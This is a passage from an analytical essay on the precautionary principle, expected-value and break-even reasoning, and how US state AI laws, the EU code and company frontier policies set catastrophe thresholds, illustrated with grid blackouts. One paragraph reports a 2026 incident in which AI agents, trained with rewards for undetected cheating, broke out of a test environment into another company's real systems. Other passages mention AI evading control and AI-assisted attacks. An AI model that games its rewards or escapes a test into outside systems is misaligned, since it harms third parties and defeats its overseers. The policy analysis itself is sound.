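If all four are true, people should take the measure. Suppose a region has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a blackout that costs $100 billion, the size GovAI studied. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a measure that prevented one in five such blackouts would be worth $20 million a year. If it costs $15 million a year, the region should pay for it. But if the measure also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an equally costly disaster, it adds $10 million a year to the expected loss. Its net benefit is then only $10 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the region should not take it.

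The premises about probability and cost are hard to defend together, because anyone who says that nobody knows the probability will struggle to show that the protection is worth its price. A break-even probability sometimes helps. The $15 million measure pays for itself if the yearly chance of the blackout is above about 1 in 1,300, so a region whose experts all give higher estimates can go ahead even if they disagree on the exact figure. The break-even probability doesn't help if their estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, because these fall on both sides of it.

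### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The precautionary principle is the view that a possible serious harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved that the harm is likely. It has at least twenty definitions, which differ on how bad and how probable a harm must look to justify action.

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Governments agreed not to treat a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone objects to this, but it gives little guidance, because people who accept it can still disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

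Julian Morris defines the strong precautionary principle as "take no action unless you are certain that it will do no harm" (reported in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*, 2022). In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that the strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because every step, including inaction, creates some risk. Under Morris's rule, a grid operator could neither connect an AI system nor refuse one, because either choice might end in disaster.

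Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule about who has to prove safety. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to research the risks. The US regulates medicines in much this way, as AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) describes. A drug company has to test a new drug extensively before the regulator approves it, and monitoring continues after it goes on sale. Drug approval has not paralysed medicine, which counts against Sunstein's objection. However, the regulator accepts good evidence, whereas Morris's wording would require certainty.

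The rarer a failure is, the harder it is to rule out by testing. To show with 95% confidence that an AI controller causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 years of operation, operators would need about 3,000 years without one, such as 100 similar grids running for 30 years each. A regulator that insisted on this standard would in effect ban the controller.

Sunstein himself accepts a version of the precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against worst cases: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits come much later, and some dangers involve Knightian uncertainty. Someone who relies only on expected value could accept the first two reasons, because they describe mistakes in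 applying it, but accepting the third requires going beyond expected value.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) adds a separate version of the precautionary principle for irreversible harm. When regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. The grid operator's test year has the same kind of option value. A months-long blackout could fall under the catastrophe version even if engineers eventually restored everything, and under the irreversible version because the deaths could not be undone.

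### Does a blackout count as ruin?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that when an action might cause ruin, its supporters must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They limit this burden of proof to risks of ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery.

Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If the chance each year is p, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is:

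P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.99% |

A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 9.5% over a century, though it seems tolerable to someone planning next year's budget. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any real risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

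That conclusion holds only if the risk stays roughly constant. If a society starts with a 0.1% yearly risk of ruin and halves it every ten years, its total risk over all time is about 2%. The arithmetic is therefore a good argument against running the same risk forever, but a weaker one against running it briefly while engineers reduce it.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that a harm lasting forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. This argument has the same weakness as Weitzman's unlimited willingness to pay. If every available option carries some chance of ruin, every option has an infinite expected loss, whether that chance is 1% or one in a billion, so expected loss cannot be used to rank them. Choosing the option with the lowest chance of ruin would rank them, but it would justify giving up any benefit for the tiniest reduction in that chance.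 Taleb and colleagues limit this problem by treating some dangers as having practically no chance of causing ruin. These include small natural variations, because nature has produced trillions of them over billions of years and life has survived.

A regional blackout is not ruin in this sense. Puerto Rico's last customers waited 11 months to regain power, but its society continued. At an annual risk of 0.1%, a region has about a 9.5% chance of at least one such blackout in a century, but it can recover and learn. Taleb and colleagues sort risks by whether the tail is thin or fat and whether the harm is local or systemic, and apply the precautionary principle only to risks that are both fat-tailed and systemic. The blackout records described earlier have tail exponents close to 1, which makes the tail fat, but the harm from one blackout stays within a region or a few countries. For fat-tailed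 risks with local harm, they recommend "rigorous risk management", which allows weighing costs against benefits.

The paper treats nuclear power in a similar way. An accident could do great harm, but with limited use the harm is local, so governments can compare costs and benefits as long as they keep the threat from becoming systemic. The same reasoning would apply to an AI controller used by one utility. If grids on several continents depended on a single model, a defect could disable the neighbours that would otherwise send help, and the case for treating the failure as ruin would be much stronger. Where to draw the line is somewhat unclear, because the paper says at one point that it aims to protect society as a whole "or a significant segment of it". A blackout affecting a third of the US for months might fit that description.

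The paper's main application, to genetically modified crops, shows how difficult the principle is to test. In 2014 Taleb and colleagues called for severe limits on these crops. They answered the objection that the crops had caused no disaster so far by saying that surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. They are right about small risks, since a technology with a 0.1% yearly risk of disaster has a 99% chance of getting through a decade without one. But by the same reasoning, the makers of a new technology could almost never win approval by pointing to its safety record. They would have to show from how it works that its failures cannot spread.

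### Pascal's mugging and very small probabilities

Critics of precaution often compare it to Pascal's mugging, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. He asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to return ten times as much the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the 100 livres, which makes the promise worth a tenth of a livre. At the same odds, a promise of 20,000 livres would be worth 20 livres, twice the contents of the wallet, but Pascal considers the larger payment much less likely.

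The mugger then offers extra days of happy life instead of money. If Pascal values each additional day as much as the one before, and thinks there is any chance the mugger is telling the truth, some number of days is large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls the general view behind this reasoning "fanaticism". On this view, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble on it is better than the sure benefit.

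An argument for precaution about AI can work in the same way as the mugger's. Someone could claim that AI might end all future human lives, multiply that enormous loss by a tiny probability, and demand almost any sacrifice. Each of the three common replies to the mugger affects the argument for precaution differently.

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) builds on Pascal's answer that larger promises are less believable. If every tenfold increase in the promise makes it 20 times less likely to be kept, its expected value halves each time and the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Probability must likewise fall faster than size grows for a power law to have a finite average. This reasoning suits a stranger's promise, because an extravagant promise is itself a reason for doubt, but it suits a power grid less well. Engineers estimate the damage from a blackout by looking at what depends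 on electricity, and a large estimate is not a reason to doubt their honesty.

Others would ignore probabilities below some cut-off. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 as impossible for practical purposes. But which risks fall below the cut-off depends on how people divide up time. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is a daily risk of about 1 in 365,000, so an official who applied Buffon's rule one day at a time would always ignore the risk, while one who applied it to the whole year would not. A cut-off also makes people pass up long shots that are worth taking.

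A third reply is that Pascal has an equally small chance of an enormous benefit if he keeps his money. Similarly, someone who imagines a one-in-a-trillion chance that an AI system would destroy civilisation should also consider a one-in-a-trillion chance that banning the system would. When there is no evidence for either possibility, the two roughly cancel out.

The estimates in the AI debate are far above these levels. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, and argues that risks at least that probable shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging. The region's 1 in 1,000 blackout is a thousand times more likely than that, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave several kinds of AI catastrophe at least a 10% chance within about five years. The chance that one particular measure makes the difference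 can be much smaller. If a company's safeguard reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout from 0.1% to 0.0999%, it has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that blackout each year. The safeguard is therefore worth $100,000 a year, which is an ordinary safety budget that the company can defend without appealing to astronomical stakes.

A more serious challenge to the probability premise is that the estimates may mean very little. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose AI Snake Oil newsletter Tokson criticised, argue that a grounded probability needs either a record of similar events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so their personal judgments can differ by orders of magnitude.

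Narayanan and Kapoor also call a risk speculative if further research could show that its true probability is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, speculative too, and want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty. They don't consider nuclear war speculative, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

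By this definition, the chance of a cyberattack on a grid isn't speculative, since attackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015. It might still be speculative whether AI could enable an attack large enough to cost $100 billion. Research is clearly the right response when it can give an answer before the danger arrives, as it did with the asteroid, but with AI the most informative evidence might not come until the disaster happens.

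### From a doom probability to a causal pathway

Even a well-founded probability of disaster would not show that a given measure reduces it. In a hypothetical example, two analysts each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The proposed measure would halve the chance of a cyberattack on infrastructure and do nothing else.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 8% | 1% |
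| Loss of control over AI | 2% | 9% |
| **Total** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Total with the measure** | **6%** | **9.5%** |

The measure lowers the first analyst's estimate by 4 percentage points and the second's by half a point. Their shared figure of 10% is not enough to tell whether the measure is worth taking.

In a critique in Breakthrough Journal, two writers who have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe turn to AI, in which they claim no special expertise. They demand that people who predict catastrophe set out the pathways to it, along with the assumptions and mathematics behind any seemingly precise figure. They expect that new risks will usually resemble old ones, and that the useful precautions will be more familiar and less sweeping than either side of the debate expects.

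One work they criticize is a 2025 RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction. By their account, RAND rejected nuclear war as a route to extinction because the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone, although a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions. But RAND accepted a scenario in which AI secretly makes large amounts of powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI system able to take over that much industry in secret could not also make more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety because it draws attention away from catastrophes that are more plausible and bad enough to matter.

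Their explanation of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 shows how pathways can help people identify specific problems to fix, which a probability of doom does not. They say that OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for cheating that went undetected, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and vast computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment, with its normal safeguards switched off.

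The writers are less convincing when they play down such incidents on the grounds that every prominent case involved models in tests designed to push their limits. They compare these episodes to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype until something fails. But the agents broke into the real systems of a company that was not part of the test, and a test flight that damages someone else's building is also an accident.

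Demanding a detailed pathway can also be too strict, because some measures work against many causes, including ones nobody has thought of. A hospital with a backup generator is protected whether the blackout comes from hackers, a faulty AI model or an ice storm. Taleb and colleagues similarly argue that analysts can study how a system is connected to see whether failures could spread, even if they don't know what would start them. It seems reasonable to ask for more detail as a measure becomes more expensive or restrictive, and so to require a specific account of the harm prevented for a ban on a type of AI model but not for a generator.

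### What restricting AI could cost

A precaution that works may still fail the cost premise. If the region's AI system saved its customers $50 million a year, banning it to prevent one in five of the $100 billion blackouts would cost two and a half times what the protection was worth. AEI warns that the precautionary principle could distort regulators' priorities, justify protectionist measures and discourage innovation. It prefers rules for specific applications of models such as ChatGPT to general rules for all of them. This approach has some appeal for infrastructure, because a regulator could restrict AI control of substations without affecting a chatbot that answers billing questions. Application rules would do less to stop attackers, who can misuse a general-purpose model without seeking a regulator's approval.

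Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that some restrictions create the dangers they are meant to prevent. They call these restrictions nonproliferation policies because they aim to limit how many people and countries have powerful AI. Examples include export controls on computer hardware, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

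Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions such as licensing can be enforced. Many organisations know how to build capable models, the costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. A society that relied on these restrictions would also be badly prepared if somebody leaked a restricted model. With fewer developers, more products would depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this risk to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Three companies already supply the models behind most AI agents, and a licensing system that reduced that number to one would make correlated failure more likely.

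Restrictions could also weaken defence. AI that finds software flaws helps attackers break in, but it also helps software owners repair the flaws first. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that defenders gain more from it overall and that withholding it would therefore be counterproductive.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, agrees about the long run. Cheap AI coding could let companies fix bugs without giving up new features, and AI agents could install updates and watch for intruders at organisations that cannot afford security staff. But Barak adds that attackers may adopt AI before defenders do. This matters more for infrastructure than for most software, because the owners of pumps and substations can take years to replace old equipment.

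Barak describes the wider choice as one between controlling access to AI, which reduces the risk of misuse, and distributing it widely, which reduces the risk that a few people gain too much power. He accepts some restrictions but wants them narrowly tailored to specific, measurable risks. In cybersecurity, he would put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers.

Taleb and colleagues worry that a specific action meant to ward off ruin may create new systemic risks, so they prefer to remove the source of the danger or put barriers between connected systems. By that reasoning, disconnecting an AI controller is safer than installing a second AI system to supervise it. This is a sensible default for complicated networks, but it assumes that the system was safer before AI was added. When attackers already have AI, taking it away from defenders does not restore the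 earlier balance.

### Resilience and measures for many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to nonproliferation is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They sort resilience policies into four groups. The first three consist of "no regret" policies, which help whatever AI turns out to be like:

- strengthening society in general, for example by protecting the free press
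- building the capacity to respond, for example through research funding and technical expertise in government
- direct defences, such as early warning systems and rules for reporting incidents

The fourth group of policies, which includes encouraging competition and releasing open models, is more controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor support these policies for now, but admit that they could make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. Supporting them is therefore a bet that AI will stay a "normal" technology like electricity, which people adopt gradually and keep under control.

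Although sceptical about AI doom, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with AI safety researchers in October 2026 that governments invest far too little in protection against catastrophic and systemic risks, including pandemics. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. It put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries, or roughly $8 billion to $15 billion worldwide, against a loss of about $4 trillion. Governments did not fund this preparation, although if it prevented the loss completely, it would break even at a yearly pandemic probability of 0.2% to 0.4%, before counting any deaths.

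Narayanan and Kapoor think the neglect is even worse in cybersecurity, where specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophes. Several years ago, Narayanan was teaching students at Princeton that cascading failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor think it is reasonable to study whether swarms of AI agents might do something similar. They still believe that warnings of human extinction from AI are sincere but mistaken, and that AI mainly amplifies existing weaknesses.

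This agreement considerably narrows the dispute. Someone who fears a rogue AI and someone who fears ordinary criminals with better tools can both support stronger defences for a water plant, even if they disagree about the probability of doom. It also eases the conflict between the premises about probability and cost, because a cheap measure that also protects against storms and equipment failures may be worth its price even if the AI risk turns out to be zero.

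Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, makes a similar case in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He favours measures that would help in many possible futures and is sceptical of those that assume a particular one. The measures he supports include requiring AI developers to disclose how they test for serious risks, protecting whistleblowers, studying how models work internally, and checking the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as banks check theirs. He would support these even if AI never became more than a very good chatbot.

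Ball thinks an AI system is unlikely to turn against humanity by itself. He argues that governments planning around that possibility would have to monitor and license computing power across the world, which would greatly reduce liberty. He also fears that early rules will lock society into a bad arrangement, or that groups trying to protect their jobs from AI will take over a regulator set up for catastrophic risks. He would bet his own money on a forecast he was only 60% or 70% confident in, but he would not base rules for millions of people on it.

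One of his examples is how AI systems will learn after release. If developers give models more text to consult, the rules for supervising them need not change much. If models instead rewrite themselves as they work, a safety test from before release could soon be out of date. A law written for one method could fail if developers use the other.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, replies that a government that waits for clarity may act too late, because rules and inspectors take time to put in place. Starting early also lets a government learn from its mistakes before much is at stake. Wiblin also disputes that taking rogue AI seriously requires global surveillance. He argues that someone who puts the risk at 10% has good reason to support many moderate measures, such as using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Ball agrees that these would help in many futures.

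Ball's change of mind partly supports both sides. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, partly because he was unsure what the risks were. About a month after legislators made their final amendments, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, and Ball concluded the dangers might arrive sooner. He supported a narrower bill the following year. He waited for evidence and then acted on it, as he recommends. But the evidence changed within weeks, and legislators needed another year to respond.

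Ball acknowledges that safety has progressed more slowly than AI capabilities. Building physical resilience can be slower still. A utility that ordered a spare transformer in mid-2025 faced an average wait of about two and a half years, while newer AI systems overtook the best ones of October 2025 within months. A measure that is worth taking however AI develops may therefore arrive too late in some scenarios.

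Barak describes blocking AI models from answering questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as a way to "buy time" for stronger defences, and the same reasoning could apply to attacks on infrastructure. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a regional blackout from 0.1% to 0.5% during the five years utilities need to upgrade their defences. This adds about 2 percentage points to the risk over that period. If developers keep the most dangerous abilities away from attackers for two years while the upgrades continue, three years of higher risk remain and the added risk falls to about 1.2 points. But if the restriction also deprives utilities of the tools they need and the upgrades stop, all five years of higher risk are still ahead when it ends. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about enforcement apply even to a temporary restriction, because a leaked model could end it early.

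## How laws and company policies define the tail

A developer that wants to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers first has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to restrict. Since 2023, AI companies and legislators have tried to turn that judgement into written tests. Most American laws set a threshold of harm, such as $1 billion in damage, while company policies rely more on what a model can do.

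### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

The first prominent definition was in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The early draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that people could use it to cause certain disasters that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. One was at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

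The final text of SB 1047 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, critical harm included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.

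Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk environment. By that reasoning, a modest model that controls a substation may need more attention than a powerful one that writes advertisements.

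California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It does not ban risky releases and does not mention critical infrastructure. As AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

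- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The 50-person threshold has no obvious scientific basis. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier draft that set it at more than 100.

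New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definition as California's SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced the Act's own definition of harm with California's. The text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches SB 53 almost word for word. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that this law is closely modeled on the other two.

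All three laws require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They also require reports of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only Illinois requires annual outside audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill, requires the auditor to check whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own plan, but does not require a finding that the risk is low.

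### The European code and the company policies

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess several systemic risks, including large-scale cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The code sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss for these risks. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but they choose their own criteria for whether the risk is acceptable.

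OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) addresses "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company names the abilities that could lead to such harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

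Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy described the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so the last row of this table is historical, like the SB 1047 row.

| Test | Deaths or injuries | Dollars | Infrastructure | Probability |
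|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage | Not named | "Foreseeable and material", no number |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Named | "Unreasonable", no number |
| EU code of practice | No number | No number | Named | Company must estimate it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | "Critical systems" | No number |
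| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No number | No number | Not named in the cyber threshold | "Expected harm", no number |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | No number in the cyber description | No number in the cyber description | Not named in the cyber description | No number |

### Missing probabilities and recovery times

None of these tests sets a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. Other industries have such limits. US aviation guidance, for example, says a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can estimate this rate because they have long records of how often pumps, wires and sensors fail.

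The laws don't put a number on "material" risk, so people can disagree about what they cover. Suppose one model has a 10% chance each year of contributing to 60 deaths, and another has a 0.1% chance of contributing to 6,000. Both have an expected toll of six deaths a year, but only the second has the left-tail risk. A developer could argue that 0.1% is too small to be material, and a regulator could answer that 6,000 deaths make it material.

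An earlier version of New York's Act was narrower. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, that wording would have excluded most left-tail risks, because a disaster with a 0.1% chance is not probable.

The tests are even less specific about recovery time. Among the company policies, OpenAI's framework comes closest to addressing it, because one of its criteria for tracking a type of harm is that people would feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it. The EU code lists difficulty of reversal among the features that help identify systemic risk, and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. None of these specifies a recovery time in days. Taken strictly, "irreversible" would exclude even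 Puerto Rico's 11-month wait for power, because the power was eventually restored.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that company policies concentrate on testing models and deciding whether to release them, and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each would file plans in advance, stating what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The registry's staff could then look for gaps, such as two utilities that both plan to call the same repair crew.

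This would bring recovery into AI policy without requiring agreement on a probability. But a plan on file may be out of date or too expensive to carry out. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Companies have reason to resist because they pay for preparation while most of the benefit goes to others.

### Three events under the same tests

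In each of the following invented events, an AI agent attacks infrastructure with no human overseeing it. The water attacks hit 12 plants, one a month, and slowly leave a region without safe tap water.

| | Brief national outage | Week-long regional blackout | Slow loss of water treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 50 million for 10 hours | 10 million for a week | 2 million by the end of the year |
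| Dead or seriously injured | 20 | 400 | 120, or 10 per attack |
| Property damage | $100 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion, or $100 million per attack |
| Lost output | $2 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| **Large enough for the state laws?** | No | Yes | Only if the 12 attacks are one incident |
| **Large enough for SB 1047?** | Only if lost output counts as damage | Yes | Yes |
| **A systemic risk under the EU code?** | Yes | Yes | Probably |
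| **Severe harm for OpenAI?** | No | No | No |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not appear in the table because their cyber thresholds give no size to compare with these events.

Whether the brief outage meets the thresholds depends heavily on what is counted. The state laws refer to property damage, but most of the cost of a blackout is lost output. Casualty counts are also open to dispute. The official death toll for the Iberian blackout was well below the threshold of 50, while Konstantinoudis and Riou's central estimate was well above it.

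The state laws cover the week-long blackout because of its casualties. The region loses $10 billion in output, but property damage is below $1 billion. The blackout is about the size that GovAI considers a more useful basis for thresholds, but it is far too small to meet OpenAI's definition. A blackout ten times larger, with 4,000 casualties, would meet that definition. OpenAI might still apply safeguards that prevent the smaller blackout, since a model able to cause it could cross the company's capability threshold.

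Together, the water attacks exceed both limits in the state laws, but no single attack comes near either. A lawyer could argue that one campaign by one agent is a single incident. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering a "series of cyberattacks".

Whether the state laws cover a disaster depends as much on its cause as on its size. If human hackers caused the same week-long blackout, using a model to write their attack tools and directing it throughout, the state laws would probably not count this as a catastrophic risk, because the model would neither act without oversight nor escape anyone's control. SB 1047 would have covered the attack if the model gave precise instructions. A blackout caused accidentally by a faulty AI controller is hard to fit under any of the three kinds of conduct in the state laws, however many people die. The state laws therefore leave out much of the danger to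 infrastructure described earlier, including attacks in which AI helps a hostile state and accidental failures of a model that many utilities share.

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down quickly, and to consider whether a shutdown could itself disrupt critical infrastructure, as it might if hospitals or grid operators had come to depend on the model. The later laws do not address the danger of disruption from a shutdown.

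### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

A developer can test whether its new model finds software flaws or completes a simulated attack, and base its capability thresholds on the results, but it cannot measure the chance that the model will help cause a regional blackout. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds themselves.

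This approach is practical because a company can run the tests before release and does not have to forecast how many criminals will try to misuse the model. To get a reliable probability, it would have to wait until attacks had happened.

However, a capability score is only one input to an estimate of risk, as Touzet and colleagues pointed out. Jackson and colleagues criticise thresholds that rely only on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as new evidence arrives. A small network with invented numbers shows how this differs from using a threshold.

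Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out a serious attack on a grid. They have a test that 90% of capable models pass, but so do 30% of models that would fail against a real grid. The new model passes. The chance that it is capable rises to:

P(capable | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

If a capable model on open sale would create a 2% chance of a blackout each year, the test result raises the estimated risk from 0.4% to about 0.9% a year. If the company sells the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and this cuts the 2% to 0.2%, the estimated risk falls to about 0.09%, even though the model's test score is the same.

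The analysts had to guess the 2%, which is the probability that nobody can measure well. A capability threshold leaves that guess out, but a company that relies on one still makes an unstated judgement about how many attackers there are and how well its safeguards work. In a network, other people can at least see where the guess is. Jackson and colleagues apply their method to phishing, for which there is far more evidence than for attacks that destroy grid equipment.

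Records of misuse can improve these guesses. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had reported a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Nobody could have learned from a benchmark score how many people would attempt such attacks or which targets they would choose.

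Meta instead bases its cyber thresholds on outcomes, such as an automated attack on a well-defended network. This is closer to a risk threshold, although Meta still has to judge whether its model could produce such an outcome.

The state laws also use the amount of computing as a substitute for capability, and capability as a substitute for the probability of harm, since they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Newsom's complaint about small models applies here too. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

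### Break-even analysis

A federal agency that wants to regulate against an uncertain catastrophe usually has to compare costs and benefits. An executive order that President Clinton signed in 1993 requires agencies to assess both for their most important rules, and a White House office reviews the results. The main instructions are in Circular A-4. The White House rewrote it in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version.

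Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, agrees with Friedman that every choice implies a probability, so agencies should quantify even extreme risks. But because the numbers are so uncertain, agencies should also explain in words why a rule makes sense. Phillips-Robins recommends that the White House tell agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold, and that it require yearly reports from agencies on the catastrophic risks in their fields.

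The 2003 circular recommends break-even analysis when an agency cannot put a value on an important cost or benefit. For a rare disaster, officials would calculate the break-even probability:

Break-even probability = yearly cost of the rule / (loss from the disaster × share of the loss prevented)

Take the week-long blackout from the table. It costs $10 billion in lost output and $600 million in property damage. If all 400 casualties died, an agency that valued each life at $11 million would add $4.4 billion, for a total of $15 billion. Now suppose a rule requires utilities to keep manual controls and backup radios, at a cost of $200 million a year, and that this would let them restore power early enough to prevent half the loss:

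$200 million / ($15 billion × 0.5) ≈ 2.7% a year

The rule pays for itself if such a blackout would otherwise happen at least once every 38 years or so. That figure changes a lot with the size of the blackout and the effect of the rule.

| Share of the loss prevented | $15 billion blackout | $100 billion blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% a year, or once in 38 years | 0.4% a year, or once in 250 years |
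| 10% | 13% a year, or once in 7.5 years | 2% a year, or once in 50 years |

An agency can make a rule look worthwhile by assuming a larger disaster or a more effective rule. It should publish the results for the whole range of assumptions, because the effect of an untried rule may be as uncertain as the probability of the disaster.

If storms and equipment failures already create a 2% yearly chance of the $15 billion blackout, and manual controls would prevent half the loss whatever the cause, a rule requiring those controls would break even once AI added only about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

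### What courts require of regulators

An agency also needs legal authority from Congress, and the wording of each law affects how much proof the agency must have. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol. The law covered fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the court decided that danger means a risk of harm, so an agency can find danger before the harm is certain. The court added that a smaller chance of a greater harm could be enough.

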